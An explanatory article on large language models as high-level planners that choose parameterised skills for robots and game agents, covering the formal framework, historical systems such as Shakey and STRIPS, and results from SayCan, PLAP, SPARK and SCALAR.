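# Large language models as high-level planners for robots and simulated agents

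## Planners, skills and executors: the background

A robot that follows requests in ordinary language has to decide what to do next and then move. Since 2022, many research groups have split these jobs between two modules, a planner and an executor. The planner is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It chooses the next step from a skill library, a fixed set of named abilities such as picking something up or going to a place, and fills in the details, such as which object to pick up. The executor turns that choice into movement. The same arrangement can control a player in a computer game, where the executor issues game moves instead of motor commands.

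### One request, three descriptions

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the mug away, in a kitchen where mugs belong on a shelf.

| Level | The same task at this level | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The mug is on the shelf | A person asks; the planner interprets |
| Skills with arguments | `goto(table)`, `pick(mug)`, `goto(shelf)`, `place(mug, shelf)` | The planner |
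| Motor commands | A rapid stream of small changes to the hand, gripper and wheels | The executor |

People tend to state the goal loosely, for example by saying "away" without saying where, so the planner must first work out what they meant. The words in brackets in the middle row are the arguments. An action plan is one skill, or a sequence of skills, with all the arguments filled in. The system must still link the word "mug" to a specific object on the table. This is called grounding.

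The bottom row contains only numbers, with no reference to a mug. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses a kitchen robot whose low-level commands set the hand's position and orientation (six numbers), open or close the gripper, and shift or turn the wheeled base.

### The four parts of a skill

A parameterised skill is a named ability with arguments to fill in. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, who built a language-model player for a strategy game, write it as a tuple of four parts, (π, Θ, I, β). For `pick(object)` they come out like this:

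- **π, the policy.** Given the current state s and the arguments θ, the policy π(a | s, θ) assigns a probability to each low-level action a. For `pick(mug)` it moves the hand towards the mug, closes the gripper and lifts.
- **Θ, the space of arguments.** This is everything that can go in the brackets. For `pick` it is the set of objects the robot might lift. Formally θ is a list of numbers, so an object enters as an index or a position.
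- **I, the precondition.** I equals 1 in states where the skill may start and 0 elsewhere. For `pick`, the gripper must be empty and the object within reach.
- **β, the termination condition.** β equals 1 in states where the skill ends, for instance once the object is in the gripper and off the table.

Cui and colleagues make I and β depend only on the state. That is too coarse for `pick`, since the mug may be within reach while the kettle is not. It is cleaner to write I(s, θ) and β(s, θ) and test each condition for the specific object.

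A skill can also end without succeeding. `pick(mug)` should end when the gripper holds the mug, but also if the mug rolls off the table or twenty seconds pass without a successful grasp. A test that looks only at the current state cannot enforce the time limit, because it cannot tell how long the skill has been running. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) handles this by letting a termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the skill began.

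### The planner's decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to write down a decision problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

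Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, changed one ingredient, the actions. Their example is a soccer robot that can kick, pass or run. Kicking takes a target and a force; running takes a velocity. A plain list of actions leaves no room for fine aim, and a single vector of numbers loses the difference in kind between kicking and running. So they made each action a pair. With U for the finite set of skills and Θ(u) for the arguments that skill u accepts:

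A = {(u, θ) : u ∈ U, θ ∈ Θ(u)}

The tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) with actions of this form is a parameterised-action Markov decision process (PAMDP). The next state now depends on both halves of the choice, T(s′ | s, u, θ), and so does the reward. The agent wants a policy μ that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and it can choose in two steps:

μ(u, θ | s) = μ(u | s) · μ(θ | s, u)

The probability of a planner's choice is the probability of the skill times the probability of the arguments given that skill. With a mug on the table and nothing in the gripper, the first factor should be higher for `pick` than for `place`, and the second should be higher for the mug than for the kettle. Any joint probability can be factored this way, so the split loses no generality. It also shows that a planner can go wrong in choosing either the skill or its arguments.

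In Masson and colleagues' simulated soccer task, a striker that learned both which action to take and its arguments, such as where to aim, scored about 35% of the time. Learning only the choice of action, with the aim frozen at its starting values, gave about 20%, and tuning everything at once with a generic search method gave 15%. Having discrete actions also helped, because a good shot goes to the left or right of the goalkeeper and the best aim therefore jumps abruptly from one side to the other. The striker had a separate shooting action for each side, which turned that jump into a choice between two options. The task is a toy problem, but *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (2023) applies the same two-step choice to industrial-style assembly.

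An action in an MDP lasts a single time step, but `pick(mug)` may take hundreds of motor steps. Sutton and colleagues handle this by having the planner make one decision per skill instead of one per motor command. The planning problem is then a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time and a reward that arrives n motor steps later is still discounted by γⁿ.

Language-model planners fit this framework loosely. The model in Cui and colleagues' system reads a description of the state and writes skills with their arguments, and it was not trained on the game's reward. The PAMDP defines what a good choice would be but does not describe how a language model arrives at one.

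### Where the parts come from

The split between planning and moving is much older than language models. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute worked on a wheeled robot called Shakey, which pushed painted blocks and wedges around a set of specially prepared rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the system's five levels: the vehicle; low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT; intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO; a planning program called STRIPS; and an executive called PLANEX, which ran and monitored the plan. The intermediate-level actions were essentially what are now called skills. One of them took two rooms and the door between them as arguments and moved the robot from the first room to the second.

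*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) planned with operators, each of which had a name with parameters, a precondition written in formal logic, and a list of facts to add to and delete from the robot's model of the world. For example, the operator push(u, x, y) stands for pushing object u from x to y, and its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at x. The program searched for a sequence of operators leading from the current model to one in which it could prove the goal. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator from the routine behind it, since applying an operator changes only the model and the robot doesn't move until the routine runs.

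According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, Shakey's PLANEX system tracked the state of the world and compared it with the precondition of each remaining action. Even so, Shakey's designers thought that detecting and recovering from errors was perhaps the hardest problem in writing the intermediate-level actions. Most errors happened in low-level routines that were too primitive to fix them, while the routines with enough information to help were several levels higher.

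Reinforcement learning worked from the bottom up, grouping small movements into larger units that Sutton and colleagues named options. An option has a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a termination condition. These are three of the four parts of a skill. In their open-the-door example, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it; the option may start wherever there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. Options have no slot for an argument, which Masson and colleagues' parameterised actions add.

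A third tradition, task and motion planning, searches for the list of skills and the exact geometry together. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the reason with a robot that has to put a pot on a stove. The obvious plan is to move to the pot, pick it up, move to the stove and place it, but the planner must still find a grasp, a resting place and a path for the arm. If a kettle occupies the burner, no choice of these will work, and the robot needs a different list of skills that begins by moving the kettle. A planner that ignores geometry can therefore produce a plan that the robot cannot carry out. The methods in the survey avoid this problem, but they assume that the robot knows the full state of the world, including the shape of every object, and that actions always have their intended effect, which is seldom true in a real kitchen.

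### What language models added

Classical planners of this kind can use only the facts and rules that someone has encoded. Before STRIPS could plan how to make breakfast, a programmer would have to write in logic that the milk is in the fridge and that the fridge must be open before anyone can take the milk. In 2022, researchers found that language models had already learned a good deal of this knowledge from text.

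In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, to plan 88 tasks, such as making breakfast, in a simulated household called VirtualHome. The models had no further training and were given only one worked example and the name of the new task. VirtualHome has 42 basic actions, each a verb that takes zero or more objects. The larger models wrote plausible plans, but on average only 18% of the plans would run. Some steps used words the simulator didn't recognise ("microwave the chocolate milk"), and others were ambiguous, like opening a TV when the right action was to switch it on.

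The remedy was to compare each phrase with all the permitted actions, substitute the one closest in meaning, and show the model the corrected step before asking for the next. Together with a worked example chosen to resemble the task, this raised the figure to 79%. Human judges found that somewhat fewer of the resulting plans would accomplish the task, as one would expect, since the closest permitted action isn't always the intended one.

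So the language model replaced the hand-written rules for making breakfast, but the people who built the simulator still supplied the skills. That division of labour has lasted. In Cui and colleagues' 2025 system, people wrote every skill as a program, including its termination test, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the skills and filled in their arguments, such as map coordinates. When GPT-4o's prompt contained the rules of the game but no example plans, the system beat 80% of the game-playing programs it played against.

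### Why not let the language model drive the motors?

If a model knows how to make breakfast, a separate executor looks like a detour. In 2022 there were three good reasons for it.

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave individual moves to an executor. A robot arm that takes fifty commands a second needs each one within 20 milliseconds, and a large language model generally takes longer than that to write a sentence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) puts the time limits of real-time control orders of magnitude below those of text generation. Cui and colleagues' game runs for thousands of steps and needs a move at every one, so they consult the language model only once per hundred steps and leave the moves in between to the executor.

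A language model on its own also gets no feedback on what happens after it answers. Ahn and colleagues imagine someone asking for help with a spilled drink and the model suggesting a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the kitchen doesn't have one. Mistakes are more serious in the physical world than in text because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a robot can't undo dropping an object.

The last reason is the training data. Recipes on the web describe when to crack an egg but not the cook's joint angles or grip force, so even a model trained on a million recipes learns almost nothing about either.

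None of these is a law of nature. Camera images help with contact and faster models help with speed, and in autumn 2026 a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, steered robot arms with no skill library at all. For the missing motor data, the main answer so far has been a different kind of network. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models meet Embodied Agents*, sort the relevant models by what goes in and what comes out:

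- A **language model** takes in text and produces text.
- A **vision-language model** takes in images as well as text, and produces text.
- A **vision-language-action model (VLA)** takes in camera images and an instruction, and produces robot movements.

Researchers first presented vision-language-action models (VLAs) as complete systems that would turn instructions into motor commands. Zhou and colleagues describe a newer arrangement in which each VLA serves as one callable skill, such as grasping or pouring, and a language model or vision-language model decides which to call. "Planner" and "executor" therefore describe roles, and more than one kind of network can fill either.

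### Loops, correct plans and successful executions

A module works in closed loop if it uses new observations to correct course while acting, and in open loop if it carries out its plan without looking again. A planner and its executor can differ in this respect. A planner that writes all four steps for the mug and never checks back works in open loop, even if its executor watches the mug through a camera throughout. Cui and colleagues' executor works in closed loop. For each active skill, it computes a sequence of moves, plays only the first, then observes the new state of the game and computes another sequence, because the opponent may have moved in the meantime.

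A plan is correct if it would achieve the goal when every skill works as described, and its execution is successful if the goal holds at the end. A robot with a correct plan for putting away a mug can still fail by dropping it on the way to the shelf. It can also carry out every step of an incorrect plan, such as one that puts away a mug with coffee still in it. Huang and colleagues measure a third property, executability, which is whether the system can parse a plan and whether each step's precondition is met. A plan to wander around the house scores very well on executability even if it doesn't achieve the goal.

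Small skill failure rates compound over a long plan. If each skill succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot never retries, it completes a correct ten-step plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a 99% success rate per skill, it completes the plan about 90% of the time.

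## The skill library and one complete decision cycle

In September 2025, Cui and colleagues published PLAP ("Plan with Language, Act with Parameter"), a strategy-game agent. It is easy to follow from end to end because its parts exchange only readable text and simple game moves.

The game is MicroRTS, a small strategy game that researchers use as a test bed. Two sides on a symmetrical grid gather a single resource, use it to make buildings and soldiers, and try to destroy each other. On the 8-by-8 map used for most of the tests, each side starts with one base and one worker. The game's interface is poorly suited to a language model because at every step it requires 78 numbers for each square, or 4,992 for the whole map, nearly all of them zeros. PLAP's skill library replaces these numbers with five named abilities.

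| Skill | Arguments | Game moves it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest Mineral | location of the mineral field | move, harvest, return |
| Produce Unit | unit type, direction | produce |
| Build Building | building type, location | move, produce |
| Deploy Unit | unit type, location | move, wait |
| Attack Enemy | own unit type, enemy unit type | move, attack |

The arguments limit what a plan can express. Attack Enemy takes a type of attacker and a type of target, so the planner can send its ranged units against enemy workers but can't single out the one worker that is about to finish a building. The skill's program picks the individual units. PLAP loses some tactical precision, but its plans are short and remain usable when a particular unit dies.

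### From prompt to plan to moves

Every 100 steps, PLAP builds a new prompt from up to six parts:

- an instruction to plan a win;
- a manual with the rules and prices (a base has 10 hit points, costs 10 resources and takes 250 time units to build);
- the five skills, each with a one-line description, and the format for writing them;
- optionally, two worked examples of good plans;
- optionally, tips from an expert, such as attacking the enemy's barracks first so that it can't train soldiers;
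- a description of the battlefield, which a small program writes out from the game's numbers.

The model replies with one skill per line, between lines that open and close the plan. Here is a made-up reply in PLAP's format for step 1,100, when the side has a base, a barracks, one worker and some resources to spend.

```
[Harvest Mineral](0, 0)
[Produce Unit](worker, south)
[Produce Unit](light soldier, east)
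[Attack Enemy](light, worker)
```

The parser, a pattern-matching program, checks each line and discards any with a formatting error, an unknown skill or an invalid argument. Here it discards the third line because the unit's name in the game is "light", not "light soldier". The other three lines go to the executor.

At step 1,100, the executor tests each skill's precondition. Harvest Mineral passes, so its program computes a route to the mineral field and back, and the executor issues only the first move. Produce Unit also passes, and the base starts producing a new worker. Attack Enemy fails because the side has no light unit, so that line stays in the plan but has no effect for now.

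A few steps later, an enemy unit blocks the worker's path. The harvesting program recomputes the route at every step, so the worker goes around the enemy without a call to the language model. When the new worker appears, the termination condition of Produce Unit is met and the executor deletes the line. The attack never starts, because the line that would have trained the attacker is gone and cannot be replaced before the next prompt at step 1,200.

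Discarding bad lines keeps the game running, but the next prompt describes the battlefield without mentioning the discarded line, so the model may well write "light soldier" again and lose another 100 steps. The fixed interval also delays the planner's response to any surprise that a skill's own program can't handle, which is why some other systems call the planner when something happens. However, a fixed interval keeps the number of calls low, with only 30 in a game of 3,000 steps.

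### How well PLAP played

Cui and colleagues tested PLAP against five programs. One moves mostly at random, two are scripts that rush the enemy with cheap units, one searches through possible sequences of moves, and the last is CoacAI, a hand-written program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. A win counted +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each version of PLAP played five matches against each opponent, and the published scores seem to be averages of the five-match totals, which would make 5 the maximum.

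The 16 versions used four language models, each with and without worked examples and with and without tips, and averaged 0.91. On the same scale, the search program scored 0.2 and the stronger of the two rush scripts scored 1.8.

Worked examples made the biggest difference, adding about 3.8 points on average for Qwen2-72B, DeepSeek V2.5 and GPT-4o mini. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.4 points without expert tips and 2.8 with tips. Cui and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs only clear instructions and that examples can hinder it, though they didn't test this explanation. Expert tips helped both with and without examples. The only two versions to outscore CoacAI were built on Qwen and DeepSeek and used both tips and examples.

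The gain from examples may not carry over to other maps. The examples were written on the same 8-by-8 map used for most of the testing, so part of the improvement could come from knowing a good opening on that map. Five matches per pairing is also a small sample.

In a second test, eight models played one another without examples, 70 matches each. GPT-4o won 84% of its matches and Gemini 1.5 Flash 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 29% and finished sixth, even though it had correctly answered all five of the researchers' factual questions about MicroRTS and six of the eight models had answered none correctly. Knowing facts about the game was evidently not enough to play it well. All eight models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a current model would perform with the same five skills.

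### Two other game players

PLAP uses one language model and doesn't communicate with anyone. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies the cooking game Overcooked, where timing is harder. Two cooks share a kitchen and must fill soup orders before they expire, making about three moves a second. One cook is a person, who may call out "chop 3 tomatoes" and later just "one more".

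The agent has three layers because a model good enough to interpret a request like "one more" was too slow to control the cooking. A large model, GPT-3.5, works out what the person wants, chats with them, and checks whether the request is complete. A smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picks from 21 skills such as "chop lettuce" or "serve soup". A scripted executor then finds the path and makes the moves. Both models receive each request at the same time, and the small one acts on the raw words until the large one finishes interpreting them.

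Because the small model often makes poor choices, its preference is only part of the score for each skill a:

score(a) = log P(a) + α · V(a)

P(a) is the probability the model assigns to the skill, and V(a) is a hand-written estimate of the skill's value in the current state of the game. The weight α is low while a request is pending, so the person's wishes dominate, and rises once the request is complete.

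The researchers then removed one layer at a time. Without the executor, the small model had to choose between up, down, left and right. It got stuck, missed every order and scored −20, the lowest possible. Without the large model, the agent kept making a soup the person had asked for only once, because nothing told it that the request was finished. Without the small model, the agent took 4.2 seconds to respond to a command with a skill, compared with 1.1 seconds for the full system, and soups burned. Sixty volunteers later played with the full system and with the two versions that still had an executor. Averaged over the four kitchens, teams with the full system scored about 116 points, compared with 81 without the large model and 69 without the small one. Both models date from 2023 or before, and faster ones have appeared since, so the −20 result applies to a small model of that time using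 raw moves.

Cui and colleagues list as a limitation that PLAP reacts to what the opponent does without modelling what the opponent intends. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around exactly that. One of its games is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which players walk around a map collecting coloured resources and then challenge each other with what they have collected. GPT-4 writes guesses about the opponent in plain English, such as "always plays rock", and predicts the opponent's next choice from each guess. A correct prediction earns the guess a reward r of 1 and a wrong one −1, and its value V changes by

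V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

Once V passes 0.7, the agent treats the guess as confirmed and plans around it. Starting from zero, V needs four correct predictions in a row to pass that threshold, and one wrong prediction would then lower it to about 0.23. The plan then becomes a list of calls such as `move_to`, with map coordinates as arguments, and a hard-coded pathfinder turns these calls into steps.

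The agent outscored every rival against all nine types of opponent in the two-player version of this game. Against one that always played paper, it earned about 60 points per game, while two agents trained by reinforcement learning earned roughly nothing. The order reversed in a prisoner's dilemma on a similar map, where one of those trained agents, OPRE, earned 103 against an opponent that always cooperates and GPT-4's agent earned 79. Such an opponent is easy to predict, so the score depends mainly on collecting resources quickly, and GPT-4 often sent its player across the map when the same resource lay nearby. As in the earlier split between skill and arguments, GPT-4 had a sound strategy and chose the right skill but gave it poor coordinates.

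### What a library entry contains

PLAP gives the planner each skill's name, arguments and a one-sentence description. Physical robots need more information about each skill. In *OpenGo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a robot dog that takes instructions through a chat app. Its library stores five fields for each skill: an identifier, the adjustable parameters, the constraints (such as terrain and motor limits), the program itself, and a text that explains to the language model when to use the skill. The model can set parameters such as speed or turning angle within fixed bounds, but it can't change the program. A new skill enters the library only after a code review and a test in simulation.

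The text field matters as much as the program, since a planner that reads a wrong description will misuse a working skill. Overlapping skills also cause errors. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026), one of the robot arms had to pour from a mug, and its library contained both `pour` and `tilt_wrist`. The planner, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sometimes chose `tilt_wrist`, which rolled the mug to the side and spilled the contents.

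### Coarse skills or fine ones

A library designer has to decide how much each skill should do. `clear_table()` would turn a whole chore into one decision, whereas `move_hand(dx, dy, dz)` leaves nearly everything to the planner. Coarse skills give the planner fewer chances to make mistakes but limit it to what the designer foresaw.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 12 language models that wrote short programs for a simulated robot arm. The seven tasks included stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. In the coarse setting, the models could call human-written functions that handled the vision and geometry. In the fine setting, they got lower-level functions, such as one that finds an object in an image and one that computes joint angles for a hand position. Average success rose steadily as the functions became coarser. Some of the credit for earlier successes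 with language-model planners therefore belongs to the people who wrote the functions. For example, a model that can call `stack_objs_in_order()` has little left to work out when the task is to stack objects in order.

The fine functions allowed behaviour that the coarse ones ruled out, such as trying a second way of finding an object when the first failed. Fu and colleagues also let Gemini 3 Pro run a program, read the error messages and a written description of what had changed in the scene, and then write more code. With that feedback, the fine functions worked about as well as the coarse ones, but this took many more calls to the model.

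A fine-grained library also can't express some tasks at all, even though each skill in it works. Grant and colleagues' system, SPARK, has five basic skills (move to a point, move by an offset, grasp, release and wait) and more than 30 specialised ones. When the researchers removed the specialised stacking skill, the planner built stacking out of the basic five and succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials. When they removed the scrubbing skill, the planner wrote a sensible zigzag of small movements but failed to wipe up the spill in all 20 trials. With the scrubbing skill, it succeeded 57% of the time.

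The zigzag fails because wiping depends on force. The hand has to descend until it touches the table, keep pressing with the right strength, and go over any patch that is still dirty. A list of basic movements fixes all the offsets in advance, so the robot can't react to contact in the middle of a stroke. Reordering the list doesn't help, because the missing ability belongs inside a skill. Even the full library has such gaps. SPARK carried a square nut to a peg in 53 of 100 trials but fitted it over the peg in only 2. A routine written specially for that task, which also controlled the arm differently, succeeded in 41 of 50.

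The specialised skills matter more for some tasks than for others. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with changed object positions or instructions, SPARK succeeded in 464 of 600 trials with the full library and 424 with only the five basic skills. Nearly all of the difference came from one group of tasks, which includes opening drawers, pushing objects and turning knobs. The basic skills were enough for picking things up and putting them down.

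One compromise is to offer both large and small skills. *MoMaStage* (2026), a planner for a mobile robot with an arm, has larger skills tied to the scene and a second level of small ones, such as opening the gripper or returning the arm to its home position. The small skills have almost no preconditions, so the planner can insert them when one large skill ends in a posture from which the next can't start, or when a large skill has failed and the robot needs to reset. A short list of fairly coarse skills is still common. *ADM-Planner* (September 2026) gives its model only navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify.

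### Names or program code

PLAP's planner writes a list of skill names with arguments. The model can instead write a program that calls the skills, an approach *Code as Policies* (2022) introduced for robots. Its prompt contains commands written as comments, each followed by the code that carries it out, and the model writes code for a new command. The code can process the output of an object detector, do arithmetic on positions and call the robot's control functions. If the model uses a function that doesn't exist yet, the system prompts it to write that function too.

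A list of skill names has no natural way to express "put each mug on the shelf until the shelf is full, then use the table", but a program can do it with a loop and an if-statement. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes between having the model select from predefined skills and having it write the control logic itself, including branches that depend on what the robot perceives.

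Program code is harder to check. PLAP can drop one bad line and keep the rest, but a program with one bad line may crash halfway through, while the robot is holding the mug. Code that runs can still fail physically, because code is discrete and symbolic while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random, as the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out. Fu and colleagues' results support this, since moving to finer functions made more programs crash, but the crashes accounted for only part of the fall in success.

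*ProgPrompt* (2022) took an intermediate approach. Its prompt looks like the start of a program and lists the available actions and objects, which keeps the model from inventing others. Grant and colleagues describe the plans as also including assertions, which test whether a precondition holds before the robot continues. SPARK has the model write a behaviour tree, an outline of named skills with a few control words for running them in sequence or in parallel, retrying after a failure, or trying an alternative. The tree can retry a grasp, but it gives the model less freedom than a full programming language would.

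Grant and colleagues compared SPARK with CaP-Agent0, Fu and colleagues' best code-writing agent, on the same seven tasks. SPARK averaged 65%, close to CaP-Agent0's 68%, although SPARK used one fairly small model and CaP-Agent0 combined three large ones. On wiping, CaP-Agent0 succeeded every time and SPARK 57% of the time. CaP-Agent0 checked the table after each round and wrote more code if dirt remained, whereas SPARK planned everything before it started wiping. The two systems also differ in their skills and controllers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing plans as code rather than as skill names. It does suggest that being able to check the table again and add to the plan matters more than which format the plan is written in.

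### Written by hand, or learned

PLAP would need a new set of hand-written skills for every new game. Cui and colleagues propose having language models write the code instead. By 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written the skills in SPARK, and the researchers had reviewed them before adding them to the library. They kept the library fixed during the experiments, so it behaved like a hand-written one. A fixed library is predictable and easy to inspect, but someone has to add a skill when the robot meets a task its skills don't cover.

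A growing library gains new skills automatically. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft. As Cross and colleagues describe it, Voyager stores behaviours as executable code and retrieves them later to solve progressively harder tasks. Fu and colleagues built a similar library for robot arms. They collected the successful programs of all 12 models, extracted the helper functions, and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the recurring ones. This produced nine general-purpose functions that later programs could call.

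Stored code can only recombine what the underlying interface offers. Voyager's programs call a ready-made library of Minecraft commands, and Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, point out that an agent of this kind never acquires motor skills of its own. Their system, SCALAR, published in March 2026, has a language model specify the skills and reinforcement learning produce the movements. It plays Craftax, a survival game in which finding a diamond takes a chain of ten or more steps, and it works in a cycle:

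1. The model reads the game's manual and proposes skills with preconditions and effects, much like STRIPS operators. It also writes a reward function and a termination test for each.
2. A filter removes any skill that the agent could never reach a position to start, or that duplicates an existing one.
3. A classical planner chains together skills that already work until the preconditions of the new one hold.
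4. From there, reinforcement learning trains a neural network to carry out the new skill.
5. After the first successes, the model compares its specification with what happened and corrects it. If anything changes, training of that skill starts again.

The corrections in step 5 greatly improved the results. The model had estimated that an agent needs 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before going for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. With corrections, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88% of games, compared with 47% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. With both the corrections and a shortcut removed, it reached 67%, but the shortcut made no difference on this task. In another task, the agent has to grow a plant and eat it, so it must stay alive for about 600 steps while the plant ripens. The manual doesn't mention this, and success rose from 0% to about 91% once the model could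 learn it from successful games.

The model needs a record of each full game because the start and end alone can be misleading. If a pickaxe requires three pieces of iron but the plan delivers only two, the plan will succeed only in the few games where a third piece happens to be nearby. A record of just the start and end of those games would suggest that two pieces are enough.

A skill can also achieve its written effect but leave the agent in a bad position. For example, "has iron" is true even if the player is almost out of health and standing next to a monster. To avoid this, SCALAR trains the skills in a chain together, so that an earlier skill gets credit when later ones succeed and learns not to end in such positions.

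SCALAR's focus on prerequisites made it worse at reaching the game's dungeon, which it entered in 58% of games, compared with between 77% and 97% for ordinary agents. Fighting isn't strictly required to reach the dungeon, so SCALAR never practised it, while the ordinary agents learned to fight because they earned rewards for every achievement. The method also needs a game state that programs can read as symbols, and a billion frames of play. A fast simulator can produce those frames in about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, but a real robot taking fifty actions a second would need more than seven months.

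For robot arms, the highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from systems that practise first. *ASPIRE* (2026) builds its library from failures. Each entry records what went wrong, when the entry applies, code that fixed the problem, and the task it came from. Grant and colleagues report that ASPIRE reached 98.9% on the same six groups of tasks on which SPARK scored 74.4%, using Claude Opus 5.5. ASPIRE had practised on 15 other arrangements of the tasks in the test, which took about 46 minutes and cost about $11 per task. SPARK had no practice and took a median of 18 seconds per attempt. The practice is well worth the time for a factory robot that repeats one job all year, but SPARK's score is more relevant to a household robot facing a request it has never had before.

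A growing library also needs a way to detect missing skills. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) describes a system that stores each skill as a separate small network with a short description, and freezes it after training so that new skills can't damage old ones. A language model picks a skill by its description and, depending on the results, keeps it, switches to another or requests a new one. In one simulated trial, the researchers withheld the skill for opening a drawer. The model tried the two nearest matches, opening a door and reaching. After both failed, the system trained a drawer skill and added it to the library. On a real arm, those failures would happen physically, and a person would then have to guide the arm through the new task. The researchers collected 35 such demonstrations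 for each skill they taught their real robot.

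## How the language model chooses the next skill

A language model can choose a skill, or a list of skills, from a robot's skill library in two ways. In generation, the model writes a step as text and the system turns the text into a permitted skill. In scoring, the system supplies the name of every permitted skill and reads the probability the model assigns to each as the next line of the plan. The planners in PLAP and SPARK use generation, while the smaller model in the Overcooked agent uses scoring.

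### Writing a step, then matching it

In their household simulator, Huang and colleagues replaced each generated phrase with the closest permitted action. To measure closeness, they listed all 47,522 permitted combinations of verbs and objects, and used a second, smaller language model to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions. For each step, GPT-3 wrote several candidate phrases. The system then chose the permitted action a, paired with a candidate phrase â, that had the highest value of

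similarity(â, a) + β · P(â)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. P(â) is GPT-3's average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) for the phrase, and β sets its weight. The plan ended when the best value fell below a threshold.

With the largest version of GPT-3, this raised the share of plans that would run from 8% to 73%, but the share that human judges accepted as correct fell from 78% to 66%. The same judges accepted 70% of the plans that people had written for the simulator. The matching handled compound phrases badly, since "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single counterpart among the permitted actions, and some plans stopped too early because no permitted action was close enough. When the system waited until GPT-3 had written the whole plan before translating it, only 40% of plans would run, because later steps built on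 phrases the simulator didn't have.

With current models, a tool call is a tidier way to choose a skill. The developer declares each skill with its name and arguments, and the model returns a structured request such as `place(mug, shelf)`. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses tool calls to run several specialised VLAs, each on a short subtask, and receives reports on their progress.

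A fixed format makes it easy to reject skills that don't exist, but a correctly formatted call such as `pick(mug)` can't be carried out if the mug is in another room. *MoMaStage* lists the usual additional constraints: filtering by feasibility, structuring the plan as a program, and running formal or geometric checks. The best-known example of feasibility filtering is SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues built for their kitchen robot in 2022.

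### Scoring every skill: SayCan

In SayCan, each skill has a short label ℓ, such as "find a sponge". Given an instruction i and the current state s, the robot runs the skill with the highest product

p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

The first factor is the language model's probability for the label as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. The second is the affordance score, which estimates the probability that the robot will complete the skill (c) if it starts now. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i). The second assumption is questionable because the language model estimates how likely words are to come next, not how useful an action would be.

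Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot is across the room from the sponge. Three of the skills might score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

If the system used only the language model's probabilities, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it can't reach. The apple is easy to pick up but wouldn't help with a spill. The robot therefore goes to find a sponge. The system adds "find a sponge" to the prompt as step 1, takes a new camera image and scores every skill again. The sponge is now in front of the robot, so the affordance score for picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the system chooses that skill next. The loop continues until "done" has the highest score.

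The affordance scores came from reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so without discounting, the expected reward from a state is the probability of success. For the real robot, people judged the attempts from video, and two out of three had to agree that the robot had succeeded. One network covered many skills by taking the skill's label as an input. The movements could come from a different network, trained to imitate human demonstrations, because imitation produced more reliable movements at the time. In that case, the score estimates the chance of success for a controller other than the one that will run.

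### The kitchen test

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on 101 instructions. Some needed a single skill ("let go of the coke can") and others more than ten. The robot had learned its skills in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged separately whether the plan was right and whether the robot had completed the task.

| Version | Correct plans | Successful executions |
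|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Scoring without affordance scores | 67% | not measured |
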